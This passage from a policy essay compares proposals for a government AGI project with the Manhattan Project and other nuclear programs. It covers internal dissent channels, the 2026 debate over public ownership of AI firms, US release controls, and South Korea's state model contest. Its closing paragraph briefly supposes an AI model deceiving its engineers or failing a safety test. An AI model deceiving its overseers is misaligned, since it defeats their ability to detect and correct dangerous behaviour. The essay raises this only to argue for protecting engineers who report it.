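Hastings-Woodhouse has the most developed answer to this. She proposes separating the team that estimates risks from the people who manage them, so that managers couldn't easily lower an inconvenient estimate. Employees could challenge a technical decision before a panel of experts from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and they could appeal. This process is modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. She also wants an emergency reporting system like the one American intelligence agencies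 introduced in 1959, which cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

A fast reporting system helps only if people are willing to use it. Mahdi Obeidi, who led Iraq's centrifuge team, could speak to Hussein Kamel directly and still gave him a false estimate out of fear. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that employees have sometimes suffered retaliation for using official dissent channels, and that it is unclear whether existing law protects them. Scientists also had little influence through formal procedures in 1945. The committee that advised on the use of the atomic bomb consulted a panel of four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists on the project protested the panel's conclusions without success.

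### The debate over public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the stock of the leading AI companies. The People's Policy Project (2026), which defends the plan, explains that the companies would pay a one-time tax in stock. The stock from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business, which would become a separate company, would be worth over $1 trillion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders soon after he announced the plan (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

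President Donald Trump was sympathetic to public stakes and said the government might take them in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the practice, counted more than 20 companies in which his administration had already acquired stakes since 2025. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposed the Sanders bill, but he acknowledged that it appealed even to conservatives and blamed AI executives for that appeal (Jason Ma, 2026).

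Supporters' arguments are mostly about power and money. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He added in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wants the government to seize the companies, not rescue them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders also worry about concentrated power but prefer a different remedy, as they explain in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they supported nationalization if investors lost faith in the companies.

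The objections come from both left and right. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values half of the seven largest AI companies at about $2.5 trillion and argues that taking it without compensation would violate the Constitution. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technology prompts similar calls for central control. The socialist magazine Jacobin published both sides. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than Sanders. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers use AI to cheapen labor and that changing who owns it would not stop this.

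Few of these arguments concern how to run a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) also concentrates on how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. But ownership could affect research, because if the government's shares carried votes, officials could help choose the directors, who appoint the chief executive. One administration might never use this power to decide how engineers train a model, but a later one could. The government would also lose money whenever it blocked the release of a valuable model, which could make it a less reliable regulator. A fund with nonvoting shares would keep officials from choosing directors, but it would not remove this financial conflict or provide the democratic control many supporters want.

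### What governments have tried so far

The closest thing to an official American AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the Department of Energy's task is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI systems that help researchers plan and run experiments. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in February 2026 it listed 26 research problems to work on. The first demonstration was due within 270 days of the order, in August 2026. Even an impressive demonstration would mainly show that government scientists can use AI well, since companies build the leading models.

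Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that such historical comparisons are comforting because everyone knows how the earlier events turned out. We can infer little about the Genesis Mission from the Manhattan Project's success, because the two differ in their goals and kind of organization.

The government has intervened more forcefully in the release of models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis calls the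 result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

These measures affected what companies could sell, not how they trained their models, and American companies kept their lead. They resemble China's controls on chatbots more than Kamel's orders to his engineers. However, companies in China can at least prepare for the test that the rules specify, which American companies cannot do when officials keep the requirements secret.

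South Korea has tried something closer to a state-run project. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to build Korean models from scratch. The government provides computing power and data, and its target is for the models to reach 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. The companies choose their own methods. About every six months, the ministry compares the models and drops the weakest teams, until two remain.

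The first round, in January 2026, eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. NC AI scored too low, and Naver Cloud was eliminated because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver was one of the country's best-known technology companies, which suggests that reputation did not exempt a team from the rules. In February the ministry added a smaller company, Motif Technologies. LG reported that its model ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models in January, which was respectable but well short of the frontier.

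Outside scrutiny also worked quickly in South Korea. Around New Year, the head of a rival company accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Within days, Upstage showed experts its training records at a public session, and the accuser apologized for not checking enough before making the accusation. In the Hanxin case, by contrast, officials ignored informants and the university threatened them with legal action.

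The contest addresses several of the nuclear lessons. It keeps rival approaches alive, gives officials regular chances to stop funding a failing team, and lets people outside the government examine the results. But a team that has to pass a test every six months may avoid research that takes longer. Teams must also build from scratch, which rules out the cheaper route that Yandex took with Qwen. And a contest for a good domestic model doesn't show how South Korea would manage a secret project that it believed its security depended on.

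### When an elected leader acts like a personal ruler

A president of a legal-rational state can still reward loyalty or punish experts who disagree with him. Courts, Congress, the press and officials' freedom to resign normally limit how far he can go. A secret, centralized AGI project would weaken all of these safeguards except Congress's control over funding, and during the Manhattan Project officials hid even the funding from most of Congress.

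In October 1949 Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Harry Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. By Hymans's standards this was not interference, because Truman chose the goal and left the scientists free to work out the method. They found that the existing design would not work, replaced it in 1951 and tested a device the following year.

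In 1954, though, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. American weapons research kept advancing after 1954, so the affair did not cause the kind of collapse Hymans describes in weaker states. But it gave government scientists a reason to keep unwelcome advice to themselves, and nobody can measure how much they withheld.

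Current American practice creates some opportunities for similar pressure. Companies depend on officials' decisions about model releases, export licenses and perhaps government ownership stakes, and the criteria are partly secret, so their chief executives have an incentive to stay on good terms with the president. This does not prove that anyone has ordered an American laboratory to use a particular method or punished one for an honest result, but both would be easier if a single project employed most of the country's leading researchers.

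Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, examines the danger of leaving so much power to one person. An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, and the chief executives of AI companies likewise decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful as a warning against giving individuals this much responsibility, but points out that AI causes harm differently, through the many people who may misuse a released model. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats.

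Her argument is a problem for Situational Awareness, which treats the government's chain of command as the solution to chief executives having too much power. Aschenbrenner would reply that the Constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained presidents for centuries, while companies' special governance arrangements have failed their first tests. This is a serious point, but those restraints work best when many people know what the president is doing. A design that moves authority from a chief executive to a president should therefore specify who can refuse an order. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is the clearest attempt to do this, though presidents would probably nominate its members.

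### Reasons to accept slower progress

Supporters of a government project can accept most of these criticisms and still want one. If frontier models become dangerous enough, preventing theft may matter more than finishing early. A government could require every researcher to follow strict security rules, whereas a company that adopted them alone would lose staff to its rivals. Supporters might even want some slowness. Aschenbrenner wants a project that can "spend some of our lead" on making systems safe. Competing companies find this hard because each fears that the others won't slow down.

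Another reason for a government-run project is legitimacy. Belfield argues that AI could change society so much that the decision to build it should have democratic consent. Voters might reasonably prefer a project that takes two years longer but answers to elected governments. They could accept the evidence that political control slows research and still support such a project.

It is harder to say whether a single project would avoid a race. It would end the race among American companies, which currently pushes each to release models quickly, but it could intensify the race with China. Belfield ranks a purely national project last on avoiding rivalry and conflict, because other countries would fear what the United States might do with the result. Chessen and Martell also expect a Manhattan-style program to provoke a militarized race, and they doubt that the United States would win it, because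 China can build power plants and data centers quickly. The Manhattan Project kept racing Germany after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. An AGI project might do the same if secrecy kept its leaders from learning, or admitting, that the threat had changed.

The safety argument also depends on good management. A project that moves slowly to be careful still needs engineers who will report that a model is deceiving them or that a safety test has failed. A politician who punishes them for such reports could end up with a project that is both slow and dangerous.
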